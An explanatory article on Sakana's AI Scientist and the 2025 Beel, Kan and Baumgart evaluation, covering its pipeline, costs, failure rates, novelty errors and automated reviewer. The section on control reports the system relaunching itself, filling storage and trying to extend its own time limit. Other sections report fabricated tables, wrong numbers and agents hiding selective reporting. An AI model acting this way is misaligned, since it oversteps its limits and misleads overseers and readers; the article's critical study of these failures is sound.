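# Beel, Kan and Baumgart's 2025 evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist

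## August 2024: what Sakana built and what it claimed

The AI Scientist is a computer program that carries out small research projects in machine learning and writes them up as papers. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released it in August 2024 and put the cost at about $15 a paper. The program uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to propose an idea, change some code to test it, write a paper about the results and then review that paper. In February 2025, Beel, Kan and Baumgart, researchers from the University of Siegen and the National University of Singapore, published an independent hands-on test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They found that the program judged novelty badly, that five of its twelve experiments failed and that its papers resembled the work of an unmotivated undergraduate, but they also called it "a significant leap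 forward in research automation".

David Ha, Ren Ito and Llion Jones founded Sakana AI in July 2023. Ha had led Google Brain's research team in Tokyo, and Jones had co-written the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design used in modern language models. The company worked on the AI Scientist with Jakob Foerster's laboratory at the University of Oxford and with Jeff Clune and Cong Lu at the University of British Columbia. *The AI Scientist*, the technical paper by Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and colleagues (2024), went online on 12 August 2024. NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024) dates the company's blog post to 13 August. Sakana AI also released the code, so outsiders could run the system themselves.

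### How the first version works

The system cannot start until a person gives it a template, which consists of experiment code that already runs, a script that plots the results, and a skeleton for the paper in LaTeX, the typesetting language most machine-learning researchers use. Lu and colleagues prepared three templates. The first trains small diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into data, on two-dimensional shapes that include a dinosaur. The second trains a small transformer to predict text one character at a time, with Shakespeare among its sources. The third is for studying grokking, a poorly understood effect in which a network suddenly becomes good at new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. All three adapt public code and are tiny by the standards of the field.

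The user supplies the template along with a short statement of the research goal and one or two seed ideas, which are example projects that show the intended direction. Sakana's seed ideas were simple, such as changing the learning rate or the batch size. Beel and colleagues had to build their own template and found that the code must follow a special format, so a researcher cannot use an existing project without adapting it.

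The model then reads the template and the archive of earlier ideas and produces a new idea in a fixed form: a name, a title, a plan for the experiment, and marks out of ten for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. Lu and colleagues warn that the model tends to overrate its own ideas. The marks may not matter much, since Beel and colleagues found no later step that used them.

The novelty check matters because the model that generates an idea also judges whether it is new, working from abstracts. The model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and gets back up to ten results per query, each with its title, authors, venue, year, citation count and abstract. It can repeat this up to ten times before it labels the idea novel or not.

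The system then passes the idea to Aider, a coding assistant that lets a language model edit files. Aider rewrites the template's experiment code and the system runs it. If the code crashes or overruns its time limit, Aider tries again. Beel and colleagues report a limit of five rounds of editing. The system drops an idea if its code never runs. When a run succeeds, the system stores the numbers and a written note on what each plot contains. It needs the notes to write about the plots because this version cannot see images.

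For the write-up, the model fills in the LaTeX skeleton, searches Semantic Scholar again for papers to cite, and compiles a PDF. Finally, an automated reviewer, which is another chain of model calls, reads the PDF's text and fills in a form based on the one used at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The form has a summary, strengths, weaknesses, numerical scores and a recommendation to accept or reject. In the version Lu and colleagues chose, GPT-4o writes five reviews and merges them. Each review costs 25 to 50 cents.

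Sakana designed the process as a loop, with finished papers and their reviews going back into the archive to inform the next ideas. In the reported runs, however, Lu and colleagues saved time by generating ideas without waiting for any paper's evaluation, and they saw no fall in the average review score. This was a reasonable shortcut, but it means the published results come from something closer to a batch process than to the self-improving community of researchers that the announcement evokes.

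### The claims

Sakana AI described the system as "the first comprehensive system for fully automatic scientific discovery". Four statements in its announcement are specific enough to test.

- The AI Scientist "automates the entire research lifecycle", from generating ideas to presenting findings in a full manuscript.
- It was "discovering novel contributions in popular areas", namely diffusion models, transformers and grokking.
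- It turns each idea into a full paper "at a cost of approximately $15 per paper".
- Its automated reviewer evaluates papers "with near-human accuracy", a claim that rests on a comparison with human decisions about 500 submissions to the 2022 ICLR conference.

The technical paper makes much the same claims in slightly narrower terms. According to its abstract, the reviewer reaches near-human performance "in evaluating paper scores", and the work marks the start of a new era of discovery "in machine learning". The announcement omits the phrase "in machine learning".

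Whether the first claim is true depends on where a research project begins. The AI Scientist did cover everything after somebody had chosen a field, written working code and sketched an example or two. Takagi and Maruyama (2024), in *"The AI Scientist" and some metascientific considerations*, pointed out that humans still set the base code, the initial ideas, the task and the domain, and described the system as "automatically executing a predefined typical research workflow". They still placed it at four on a scale of autonomy from zero to six, within limited domains. Beel and colleagues at first assumed that a prompt alone would be enough, and they count the template as a serious limit on the system's autonomy. Sakana AI did disclose the template. Its announcement describes the system as starting from "a simple initial codebase" and explains the template a few paragraphs later, but the bullet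 points mention neither.

### Sakana's own results

Lu and colleagues ran four language models on each of the three templates and reported, for each template, how many ideas survived each stage. The combined totals are below.

| Model | Ideas | Labelled novel | Experiments completed | Papers | Total cost | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 | about $900 | $20 |
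| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 | about $750 | $9 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 | about $30 | $0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 | about $360 | $5 |

The GPT-4o results are the most relevant here because Beel and colleagues used that model in their test. Across the three templates (diffusion, language modelling and grokking), GPT-4o produced 154 ideas and labelled 136 of them novel. It completed experiments for 69 ideas and turned 45 of those into papers. Each template cost about $300, which works out to about $20 per paper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also started with 154 ideas. It labelled 146 of them novel, completed experiments for 83 and turned all 83 into papers, at a total cost of about $750, or $9 per paper.

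So the advertised $15 is fair for Claude but too low for GPT-4o, which exceeded it on all three templates. Lu and colleagues explain that GPT-4o often wrote LaTeX that would not compile, and 24 finished experiments never became papers. If all 69 had, the same spending would have averaged about $13 per paper. To the company's credit, these averages include the cost of the failures, but they almost certainly leave out the hardware. A run of about fifty ideas occupied eight Nvidia H100 processors for some 12 hours, or 96 processor-hours, and each DeepSeek run cost about $10 in total. Even if all of that went to hardware, it would put an H100 at ten cents an hour, far below what anyone charged for one in 2024. Lu and colleagues say that cheaper processors would probably have worked as well, since the experiments barely used the H100s. The totals also don't appear to include the cost of paying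 the people who wrote the templates.

About half of the ideas that GPT-4o had labelled novel (69 of 136) led to an experiment that ran. For Claude, the share was 57%. A reader of the results tables in August 2024 could have predicted that a large share of a new user's experiments would fail.

The novelty column is hard to use as evidence for "novel contributions". GPT-4o labelled all 51 of its grokking ideas novel, and the four models together gave that label to 515 of their 616 ideas (84%). Lu and colleagues caution against comparing models on this measure, because each one assessed its own ideas. They add that different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas, so the 515 include an unknown number of near-duplicates. The only other evidence is the team's opinion of ten papers that it selected from its own system's best work. Some of these opinions are favourable.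 For example, the team says that a comparison of ways to initialise a network's weights in the grokking template "provides an interesting result".

Sakana AI announced that the system could produce papers its automated reviewer would judge a "Weak Accept" at a top conference, which corresponds to a score of 6. This was accurate, but it described the best result from 290 papers. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and template, Claude on diffusion models, produced such a paper. Average scores ranged from 2.0 to 4.05, and none of the ten selected papers scored above 5.

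### What Sakana disclosed, and where

The technical paper is more candid about these problems than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Lu and colleagues write that Aider fails to implement a significant fraction of the ideas, and that it may implement others incorrectly in ways that "can be difficult to catch". Because the system runs few experiments per idea, it struggles to make fair comparisons with a baseline, such as those that hold network size or running time constant, and this "often leads to deceptive or inaccurate conclusions". In the language-modelling template, a few ideas scored well because they leaked information about the characters the model was supposed to predict. The system also sometimes fails to find the most relevant papers to cite, and it has trouble telling which of two numbers is larger.

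The list also includes hallucinated results, findings that no experiment produced. An early writing prompt asked for ablation studies, which test a method with parts removed. When the system had not run any, it sometimes made up the whole table. Lu and colleagues say they fixed this by telling the model to report only results it had observed, but they still describe invented facts, such as hardware details, as frequent. Overall, they advise against taking the scientific content "at face value" and recommend treating the papers as hints of promising ideas.

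Some of the failures had more to do with controlling the program than with the quality of its science. One experiment contained code that repeatedly relaunched the system until a person stepped in. Another filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran too long, the system sometimes tried to extend its own time limit instead of making the code faster. Lu and colleagues recommend strict sandboxing, which means running the program where it can do no damage. The announcement describes two of these episodes under the heading "Bloopers" and refers readers to the safety discussion in the paper.

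Sakana's blog post announcing the system also lists limitations, and it differs from the paper mostly in what it omits. It includes the lack of vision capabilities, wrong implementations, unfair baselines and errors in comparing numbers. Only the paper mentions the missed citations and invented tables and warns against taking the system's output at face value. In the blog post, Sakana mentions "occasional flaws" and expects later versions to improve, probably dramatically. The two documents don't contradict each other, but far more people read a blog post than the eighth section of a technical paper.

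Sakana AI's announcement described one generated paper more favourably than Lu and colleagues did. The paper, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", splits a diffusion model into one branch for overall structure and another for detail. The announcement's caption mentions a slightly unconvincing interpretation, then credits the paper with "an interesting new direction" and good results in experiments that the AI Scientist "itself conducted and peer reviewed". Lu and colleagues checked the paper's main numbers against the logs and found them correct, including a 12.8% reduction in error on the dinosaur data. They also found that the branch for detail used only the first two dimensions of its enlarged input, which in effect left the input no larger than before, that the paper named the wrong processors, and that it reported a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". They judged that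 the system worked at about the level of an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea without fully understanding why it succeeds. In the peer review that the caption mentions, the automated reviewer gave the paper 5 and recommended rejection.

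## February 2025: the test of ideas and experiments

Six months after the release, much of the enthusiasm for the AI Scientist was still based on material from Sakana AI. Beel and colleagues note that its most positive reviewers had never run it, while some people who had tried to run it reported installation problems in online forums. The team knew of no thorough outside assessment that used direct experiments, so they carried one out.

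The test grew out of a sabbatical during which Joeran Beel, who heads the Intelligent Systems Group at the University of Siegen, visited Min-Yen Kan's research group, WING, at the National University of Singapore in October 2024. According to WING's *Assessing the AI Scientist*, the team installed and tested the system during the visit. Moritz Baumgart, an undergraduate at Siegen, worked remotely as a research assistant. The team took its test problem from recommender systems, one of the research fields listed for Beel on WING's *Joeran Beel* page.

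Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) posted the first version, *An Evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, as a preprint on 20 February 2025, with a footnote saying they had no ties to Sakana. In the subtitle, they asked whether the system was wishful thinking or a step towards "Artificial General Research Intelligence", their name for AI that falls short of general intelligence but does research indistinguishable from a human's. They dropped "General" in a revised preprint, leaving Artificial Research Intelligence, or ARI. The article then appeared in SIGIR Forum, a periodical for information retrieval researchers, as *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), with the new subtitle "Bold Claims, Mixed Results, and a Promising Future?" It is in the June 2025 issue, although its publication record gives the month as October. SIGIR Forum (2025) lists it under opinion papers.

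Both preprints contain the same table of results from twelve experiments, but the criticism and praise are stronger in the revised version. The first abstract calls the system "a milestone" that fell short of expectations. The revised abstract lists "several critical shortcomings" and then describes a "significant leap forward".

### The set-up

Beel and colleagues ran the system with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Baumgart, then a third-year computer science student, did all the installation and coding and ran all the experiments. They describe Baumgart as strong in Python but with only basic knowledge of machine learning, and they expect a typical user to know more.

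The task came from green recommender systems, a research area focused on reducing the carbon footprint of software that suggests films, products or articles. The team gave the AI Scientist a template and told it to find new ways to make the code more energy-efficient.

The template trained an algorithm called FunkSVD on MovieLens-100k, a public collection of 100,000 film ratings from one to five stars. Such ratings form a large table with a row for each user and a column for each film, and most of the table is empty because most people have rated only a few of the films. FunkSVD fills the gaps by giving every user and every film a short list of numbers, called factors. To predict a rating, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

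predicted rating = (user factor 1 × film factor 1) + (user factor 2 × film factor 2) + …

The factors start out roughly random. The algorithm compares one known rating with its prediction, adjusts both lists slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next rating. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and half of the ideas the AI Scientist later generated were variations on it.

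The team split the ratings 80/10/10, the usual division into data for training, tuning and testing. The template scored the predictions by root mean square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √(average of (actual rating − predicted rating)²)

A lower RMSE is better. Because the formula squares each error, a prediction that is two stars out counts as much as four predictions that are each one star out. RMSE measures accuracy and doesn't account for energy use. Beel and colleagues don't mention any energy measure in the template, so the system, whose only goal was to improve energy efficiency, apparently had to find its own way to measure it.

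Beel, Kan and Baumgart gave the AI Scientist two seed ideas. The first was adaptive learning rates, which change the size of SGD's steps to shorten training. The second was e-fold cross-validation, a way to measure a model's performance with less computation. Beel's group had proposed e-fold in 2024, and Baumgart was first author of one of the papers about it. The team knew that neither idea was new. The AI Scientist then generated ten ideas of its own.

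### Twelve ideas, all labelled novel

The system labelled all ten of its own ideas and both seed ideas novel. It could run up to ten rounds of searches per idea, which could return about a hundred abstracts in total. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, add that it can refine each search using the previous results. But the procedure favours a verdict of novelty because the model marks an idea as novel if it finds no clear match. A badly worded query can therefore lead it to label an unoriginal idea novel.

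The clearest mistake is micro-batching, which means updating a model after each small group of examples instead of after each one. Beel and colleagues cite a 2018 journal article on the technique. They also name hybrid matrix factorization, a broad family of methods that combine FunkSVD's approach with others. In the first preprint, they call it reasonable but "neither novel nor directly related to energy efficiency".

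The system missed literature on e-fold cross-validation that the team itself had written. Papers using that exact term were available on Semantic Scholar. They were probably too recent to have been in GPT-4o's training data, so the search was the system's only realistic chance of finding them. However, Beel and colleagues don't say whether the database already held those papers on the day of the search. They also wrote the seed file, which gave e-fold a novelty score of seven out of ten, although such scores seem to have no effect.

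Four of the twelve ideas were already known, but two of those four came from Beel and colleagues. Of the ten generated ideas, they identify only micro-batching and hybrid matrix factorization as established. They describe many of the others as existing techniques, such as pruning, applied to matrix factorization, and allow that some may be new within recommender systems. The revised abstract's statement that "several" generated ideas were wrongly classified therefore goes a little beyond the two named examples. The copy of the abstract on their own website has "many" instead of "several".

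Beel, Kan and Baumgart suspect that the AI Scientist relied on keyword matching rather than a deeper synthesis of the literature. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The model reads abstracts as well as choosing search terms, so the fault could lie in its queries, the database's ranking of results, or its assessment of what it found, and each would need a different fix.

It is unremarkable that all twelve ideas were labelled novel. In Sakana's own runs, GPT-4o labelled 88% of its ideas novel. If each of the twelve had independently had that chance of passing, all twelve would have passed about 22% of the time. The label isn't automatic, since the system occasionally rejected an idea in the team's earlier trials. Still, when a filter passes nearly nine ideas in ten, passing it is very little evidence that a particular idea is new.

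### The dispute over reused ideas

A wrong novelty label matters more when the idea recognisably belongs to someone else. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that resembled 50 AI-generated research documents. A score of 5 meant that the method matched existing work point by point, and a 4 meant substantial borrowing. After checking with the source papers' authors, Gupta and Pruthi found that 24% of the documents deserved a 4 or a 5. Including the cases that those authors had not confirmed raises the figure to 36%. Some of the documents came from the AI Scientist. Early in the study, Gupta assessed ten examples from that system and one other, and at first gave six of them a 4 or a 5. Gupta and Pruthi then adjusted those scores after checking with the source papers' authors. The ten examples mix two systems, so they give no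 separate rate for the AI Scientist.

Peer reviewers objected that the study had no human-written papers for comparison, that 40 of the 50 documents came from one other system, and that telling experts to presume plagiarism would encourage them to find it. Gupta and Pruthi answered the last point with an analogy: someone told to look for bugs in a program will find more of them, but the bugs are real and others can confirm them.

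Gupta and Pruthi's estimate of plagiarism in human papers was less convincing. They used a language model to extract complaints about plagiarism from old peer reviews at four conferences, and got rates between 0.8% and 6.3%. But they themselves argue that experts overlook borrowed ideas unless asked to look for them, and nobody had asked these reviewers. The true human rate is probably higher, by an unknown amount. The study still won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, where they published it in July 2025.

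In another experiment, more directly relevant to the AI Scientist's novelty check, they tested automated detectors on ideas that a language model had deliberately plagiarised, and the detectors did badly. The area chair who summed up the reviews noted that the main bottleneck was finding the similar source document, a step the AI Scientist's check also depends on.

In August 2025 Nature published a feature on the subject by the journalist Ananya. WING's *What counts as plagiarism?* quotes Kan's comment in the feature about AI research tools: "We need to find the right way of using them". Beel describes the feature at greater length on the Intelligent Systems Group's website. The researcher Byeongjun Park described AI-generated manuscripts that closely resembled Park's own methods but were not similar enough to count as plagiarism. Debora Weber-Wulff, who studies plagiarism in Berlin, thought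 that stealing an idea, unlike copying text, was almost impossible to prove. Sakana's team replied that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions that human authors also commonly make.

That reply partly answers the charge of plagiarism, but it doesn't support the claim that the system was discovering "novel contributions". If an earlier paper already contains the method, the idea isn't new, whatever the reason for the missing citation. The team has since taken the problem more seriously. In their 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues list reusing other people's ideas without proper credit among the risks of automated research. The definition of plagiarism is also still unsettled. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a commentary in Nature Machine Intelligence that was still discussing the options in May 2026, and places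 the responsibility for attribution on the scientists who use the tools.

### Five failures out of twelve

The system judged all twelve ideas novel, then tried to run an experiment for each. The table shows the outcomes and the net number of characters that Aider, the coding assistant, added to the 6,260-character template.

| Idea | Outcome | Added in round 1 | Added in rounds 2–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
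| E-fold cross-validation (seed) | Ran | 818 | 0 |
| Adaptive learning rate (seed) | Ran | 95 | 1,202 |
| Factor pruning | Failed | – | – |
| Dynamic factor adjustment | Ran | 538 | 0 |
| Green metrics | Ran | 168 | 417 |
| Quantized SGD | Ran | 1,173 | 408 |
| Time-aware early stopping | Ran | 392 | 4 |
| Interaction-priority SGD | Failed | – | – |
| Micro-batching | Failed | – | – |
| Sparse-aware SGD | Ran | 524 | 1 |
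| Cluster-aware SGD | Failed | – | – |
| Hybrid matrix factorization | Failed | – | – |

Beel and colleagues attribute all five failures to unresolved coding errors and report that the system often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. Both seed ideas ran, so the failures were five of the ten ideas that the system had generated. They included micro-batching and hybrid matrix factorization, two well-known techniques that the system had labelled as novel.

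The overall failure rate was 42%, but twelve experiments are too few to estimate it precisely. The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 19% to 68%. Even this is probably too narrow, because it assumes that the failures were independent, and all twelve experiments modified the same short program.

Sakana's own tables imply failure rates of 49% for GPT-4o and 43% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 among the ideas each model had labelled novel. Beel's twelve ideas had all received that label, so the comparison is fair. The test therefore confirmed a weakness that Sakana had already disclosed. The confirmation is useful because it comes from outsiders working on a template that Sakana did not write.

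### The e-fold experiment

The experiments that ran are more informative, because Beel, Kan and Baumgart knew the subject well enough to judge whether the code tested what it was supposed to. They describe the e-fold run in the most detail.

K-fold cross-validation divides the data into k equal parts, often five or ten. It trains the model k times, each time holding back a different part and measuring the error on it, and then averages the k errors. This gives a steadier estimate than a single test but takes k times as much computation. E-fold cross-validation tries to reduce that computation by stopping once the estimate looks reliable enough, so the number of parts tested, e, isn't fixed in advance. It changes how much computation goes into evaluating a model, but doesn't change the model.

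The AI Scientist planned to try e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2, so it never tested the flexible choice of e that defines the e-fold method. It also failed to rerun the k-fold baseline. Its results still made e-fold look better than k-fold, which Beel and colleagues call "an impossible outcome".

Suppose, for example, that a model's errors on five parts of the data are 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97. The full five-fold estimate is 0.95. Stopping after two parts gives 0.935, which looks better only because those parts happened to be easier; the model and its predictions are the same. Stopping early can lower the estimated error by luck, but it can't make the recommender more accurate. At most, e-fold can give about the same estimate with less computing.

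Beel and colleagues suggested in the first preprint that statistical noise or a faulty baseline might explain the apparent gain, but they later removed that sentence. A faulty baseline seems quite likely. The template, as they describe it, scored the model on one fixed split of the data and did not use k-fold. Unless the system wrote its own k-fold baseline, it had nothing suitable to compare e-fold with.

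Anyone who understood e-fold would have treated the result as a sign of a bug, but the AI Scientist wrote a paper about it. Beel and colleagues conclude that the system "cannot critically assess its own results" and point to many similar cases in their code repository. They don't say how many of the seven completed experiments were sound, which would have been more useful than the failure rate. If the e-fold run is discounted, at least six of the twelve ideas produced nothing usable.

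### How much code the system changed

The abstract also reports that each round of editing added only 8% more characters on average, which the authors take as a sign of limited adaptability. But that figure is correct only for the first round, when Aider added an average of 529 characters. It added 118, 83, 66 and 21 in the next four. Over all five rounds the average was about 2.6% of the template's length, and the finished programs were about 13% longer than the template. Growth of 8% in every round would have made them 47% longer. The correct figures support the authors' conclusion more strongly, since they show even less change.

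These counts are much weaker evidence of the system's limits than the e-fold run. They are net counts, so deleting 500 characters and writing 500 different ones registers as zero. Changing a 2 to a 3, the edit that the e-fold experiment most needed, would also have registered as zero. It also isn't clear that all five rounds were attempts to improve the code. Lu and colleagues describe a plan of up to five experiments per idea, with up to four further attempts at each when the code crashes. If the rounds in the table correspond to those planned experiments, some of the zeros may mean only that working code ran again. And a good idea in machine learning can take very few characters to write.

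### The limits of the test

Beel and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one research domain, one template and a fixed pair of seed ideas. The single template is probably the most serious limitation. They wrote it themselves, in a format that was new to them, and its organisation may have contributed to some of the five failures. A second template would have helped to separate the system's weaknesses from the template's. They also report only one main run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

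The choice of model probably had a limited effect on the failure rate. Sakana's team had ranked GPT-4o second, behind Claude Sonnet 3.5, but the two models' failure rates in Sakana's tables differed by six percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in a sample of twelve. The choice may have mattered more for the quality of the experiments that ran, which the test did not compare across models. By February 2025 this version of GPT-4o was nine months old, and Sakana had added support for other models since the experiments. The results apply to the first version of the AI Scientist with a model from mid-2024.

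One advantage of the narrow scope was that the evaluators knew the field. Someone without a background in cross-validation could easily have accepted the e-fold result, and a test across ten fields would have needed specialists in each. Beel and colleagues published their code and a container file that recreates the software environment, so another group could repeat the runs with a different model or more ideas.

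## February 2025: the papers, the reviews and the cost

The AI Scientist wrote a paper for each of the seven experiments that ran. The papers were six to eight pages long, with a median of seven, and six of them contained tables or charts. Beel and colleagues read them closely and found problems with the references, structure and numbers, although the papers looked like research at a glance.

The papers had between two and nine references each, with a median of five. Only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later, and the papers often cited old standards such as Goodfellow's textbook *Deep Learning*. All seven papers had poor related-work sections, many of which cited irrelevant work. The e-fold paper cited none of the existing work that the novelty check had missed, although the system can run up to 20 more rounds of searches while writing, according to Sakana's technical paper,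 *The AI Scientist*.

Four of the seven papers had structural faults, such as missing figures, repeated figures or text, and an unfinished section with only the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Four contained wrong or hallucinated numbers, including model settings and performance figures. Beel and colleagues don't say how many papers had both kinds of fault, but at least one must have, and at most three had neither. They also don't separate numbers the system invented from numbers it copied wrongly. Sakana's instruction to report only observed results clearly wasn't enough to prevent these errors. With only seven papers, though, the 95% interval for the share with wrong numbers runs from about 25% to 84%.

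Papoyan, a student at Siegen, later repeated the test for a machine-learning course, using the same model, dataset and algorithm, and got similar papers (*AI Scientist in Practice*, 2025). Three of eight runs failed. The other five produced papers with a median of four references, mostly from 2009 to 2017, and one paper on film recommendations cited the transformer for no good reason. Several had empty frames with file names where the plots should have been. Papoyan planned to check the numbers in each abstract against the tables but reports no count of mismatches, so the repeat confirms the short reference lists and missing figures but not the rate of wrong numbers.

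### A saving of one second

One of the seven papers claimed to make the algorithm more energy-efficient. As evidence, it reported a better RMSE and a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use went up.

Energy use depends on both time and power:

energy = average power × running time

The running time fell by 0.9%, so a 0.9% rise in average power would have cancelled the energy saving. Beel and colleagues do not mention any measurement of power, and the paper did not discuss what the extra memory meant for its claim.

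The paper included no significance test, so the one-second difference may also have been noise. If the running time of identical code had a standard deviation of two seconds, the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 seconds (2 × √2), and two runs of the same program would differ by at least one second about 72% of the time. A researcher would then need about 63 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a real one-second saving at the usual 5% significance level.

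Beel and colleagues also object that an algorithm optimised to save energy should be expected to lose accuracy, and that the paper did not explain why the opposite happened. This objection is weaker, because stopping training earlier, for example, can save time and also improve accuracy on new data by preventing overfitting. They also exaggerate slightly in their abstract when they write that the experiment consumed "more computational resources", since it used more memory but marginally less time. Their main criticism, that the paper's own figures did not support its claim, still holds.

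### Contradictions in newer systems

Newer research agents still make claims that their own data contradict. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarises several studies. In one, the benchmark MLR-Bench, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. In another, InnovationEval, agents repeated nearly identical training runs many times and submitted the best one for each dataset, mentioning this only in passing or not at all. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared once the evaluator removed the effect of that selection.

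According to *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), some fabrication happens when an agent's code fails and the agent generates placeholder data, then continues as if the analysis had worked. The paper also cites the 80% figure, but as a share of all agent-generated results rather than only of inspected cases.

The most detailed evidence comes from Eulig (2026), in *Position*, who asked agents to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons using the arrival times of light at a simulated detector. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models, the agent's result held up on the data it presented, but its explanation was false or overgeneralised. One Gemini agent argued that electrons always produce a wider spread of arrival times than muons, but its own data showed the reverse at two of the three distances it tested.

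The same agents did well at other parts of the task. When Eulig supplied the right measure, all five Claude agents computed it correctly and warned that it became unreliable at the longest distance. All five also rejected a false claim that Eulig had planted in the instructions, though one then defended its chosen measure with statements that its own tables refuted. They did considerably better than the AI Scientist did in the e-fold experiment, where it never noticed that its result was impossible. The study covers one simulation, Eulig alone classified the runs, and both model families have had newer releases since. It shows that the failure still occurred in 2026, but not how common it is.

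### The automated reviewer

Sakana based its claim of near-human reviewing on the automated reviewer's balanced accuracy on the 500 ICLR submissions:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects)

The best version of the automated reviewer accepted 61% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and rejected 69% of those it had rejected, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. The human figure was 66%. Guessing or rejecting every paper would give 50%.

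That human figure comes from a different conference, NeurIPS, which in 2021 sent some of its submissions to two separate committees and measured how often they agreed. In Sakana's test, the accepted papers were final versions, which authors had been able to improve after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions. *The AI Scientist* discloses this difference, which may have helped the reviewer.

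Sakana's paper also reports that the automated reviewer's scores correlated at 0.18 with the average human score, while two individual humans' scores correlated at 0.14. It concludes that the reviewer agrees more closely with the average human than humans do with each other. But averaging reduces noise, which makes an average easier to match than a single score. If any two humans' scores correlate at 0.14, one human's scores should correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others, which is slightly better than the automated reviewer's 0.18.

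Beel and colleagues first looked at the AI Scientist reviewer's assessments of the seven generated papers. It recommended rejecting all seven, often because the paper relied on a single small dataset. That criticism was fair, but the human-written template caused the problem. The reviewer also raised valid concerns about weak theory and possible bias, but it missed the repeated text, the missing sections and the flawed results. Beel and colleagues say it identified none of the truly serious problems. The rejections are weak evidence of good judgement, because none of the 45 papers that GPT-4o wrote in Sakana's own runs scored above 5, and a reviewer that required a 6 for acceptance would have rejected all of those too.

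They then tried the automated reviewer on ten human-written papers from OpenReview, a website that publishes submissions and decisions. Human reviewers had accepted five and rejected five. The automated reviewer rejected nine, but Beel and colleagues describe those nine inconsistently. They write that the nine included four papers that humans had accepted, and that the only paper it accepted was one that humans had rejected. If the second statement is true, the automated reviewer rejected all five human-accepted papers and agreed with the humans on four of the ten. If the nine included only four human-accepted papers, the paper it accepted was the fifth, and it agreed with the humans on six. The first preprint and the revised version contain the same contradictory sentence.

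The reviews were probably harsh because Beel and colleagues used the reviewer's recommendations to accept or reject without adjusting them. They describe the recommendation as part of the output and don't mention applying a threshold to the score, which each review also contains. Sakana reached 65% by ignoring the recommendation and counting every paper with a score of at least 6 as accepted, a step it calls calibration. Without calibration, GPT-4o rejected 76% of the papers ICLR had accepted and 96% of those ICLR had rejected. Its instructions encouraged rejection. If it was unsure about a paper, it was supposed to "give it bad scores and reject it".

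A single acceptance is consistent with Sakana's uncalibrated error rates. At those rates, the reviewer would accept an average of 1.4 papers out of five good and five bad ones, and one or none about 58% of the time. The calibrated version would accept an average of 4.6, and one or none less than 2% of the time. If the reviewer accepted only one paper, the uncalibrated rates also make agreement on six papers between seven and eight times as likely as agreement on four. So the word "four" is probably right and the description of the accepted paper wrong, although only the original reviews could settle it. All of this assumes that the ten papers resembled Sakana's sample.

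In 2026 Lu and colleagues reported results in Nature for a new version of the reviewer based on o4-mini, a later OpenAI model. Its balanced accuracy was 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. The 66% is therefore a better guide to how the reviewer will do on new papers. Sakana AI quoted the 69% in its announcement and said that the reviewer "matches human performance", but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with NeurIPS "is not exact".

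| Reviewer | Accepted papers it rejected | Rejected papers it accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, uncalibrated (Sakana, 2024) | 76% | 4% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, calibrated (Sakana, 2024) | 39% | 31% | 65% |
| Beel's ten papers, if it agreed on six | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% |
| Beel's ten papers, if it agreed on four | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40% |
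| o4-mini, papers from 2017–2024 (2026) | 17% | 45% | 69% |
| o4-mini, papers from 2025 (2026) | 17% | 52% | 66% |

The automated reviewer's balanced accuracy has barely changed since 2024, but it now makes different errors. The version that Beel and colleagues tested rejected nearly everything, while the 2026 version accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. ICLR's main conference accepted 32% of submissions in 2025. At that rate, and with these errors, humans would have accepted about 43% of the papers that the new version accepts. Its approval is therefore modest evidence that a paper is good, which matters because Lu and colleagues use it to measure how much their system's papers have improved.

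### Money and hours

Beel and colleagues paid OpenAI $42 for the main run, or $6 for each of the seven papers, excluding electricity and hardware. Sakana had paid about $20 a paper with the same model. Part of the difference is that each idea cost $3.50 in the Siegen run and nearly $6 in Sakana's. The rest is that every Siegen experiment that ran became a paper, while about a third of those in Sakana's GPT-4o runs did not. The abstract's range of "$6-$15" combines the measured $6 with Sakana's advertised $15, which Beel and colleagues judged realistic for more complex experiments.

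Human time was the larger burden. The team, mainly Baumgart, spent 25 hours on the papers, or about 3.5 hours each. Writing the template took 15 hours, and seed ideas, checking outputs and refining results took the other 10. Installation took five more hours, which would raise the average to 4.3. A second batch of papers could reuse the template and would need much less work. Papoyan, who didn't write a new template, spent seven hours on set-up and about €9 a paper.

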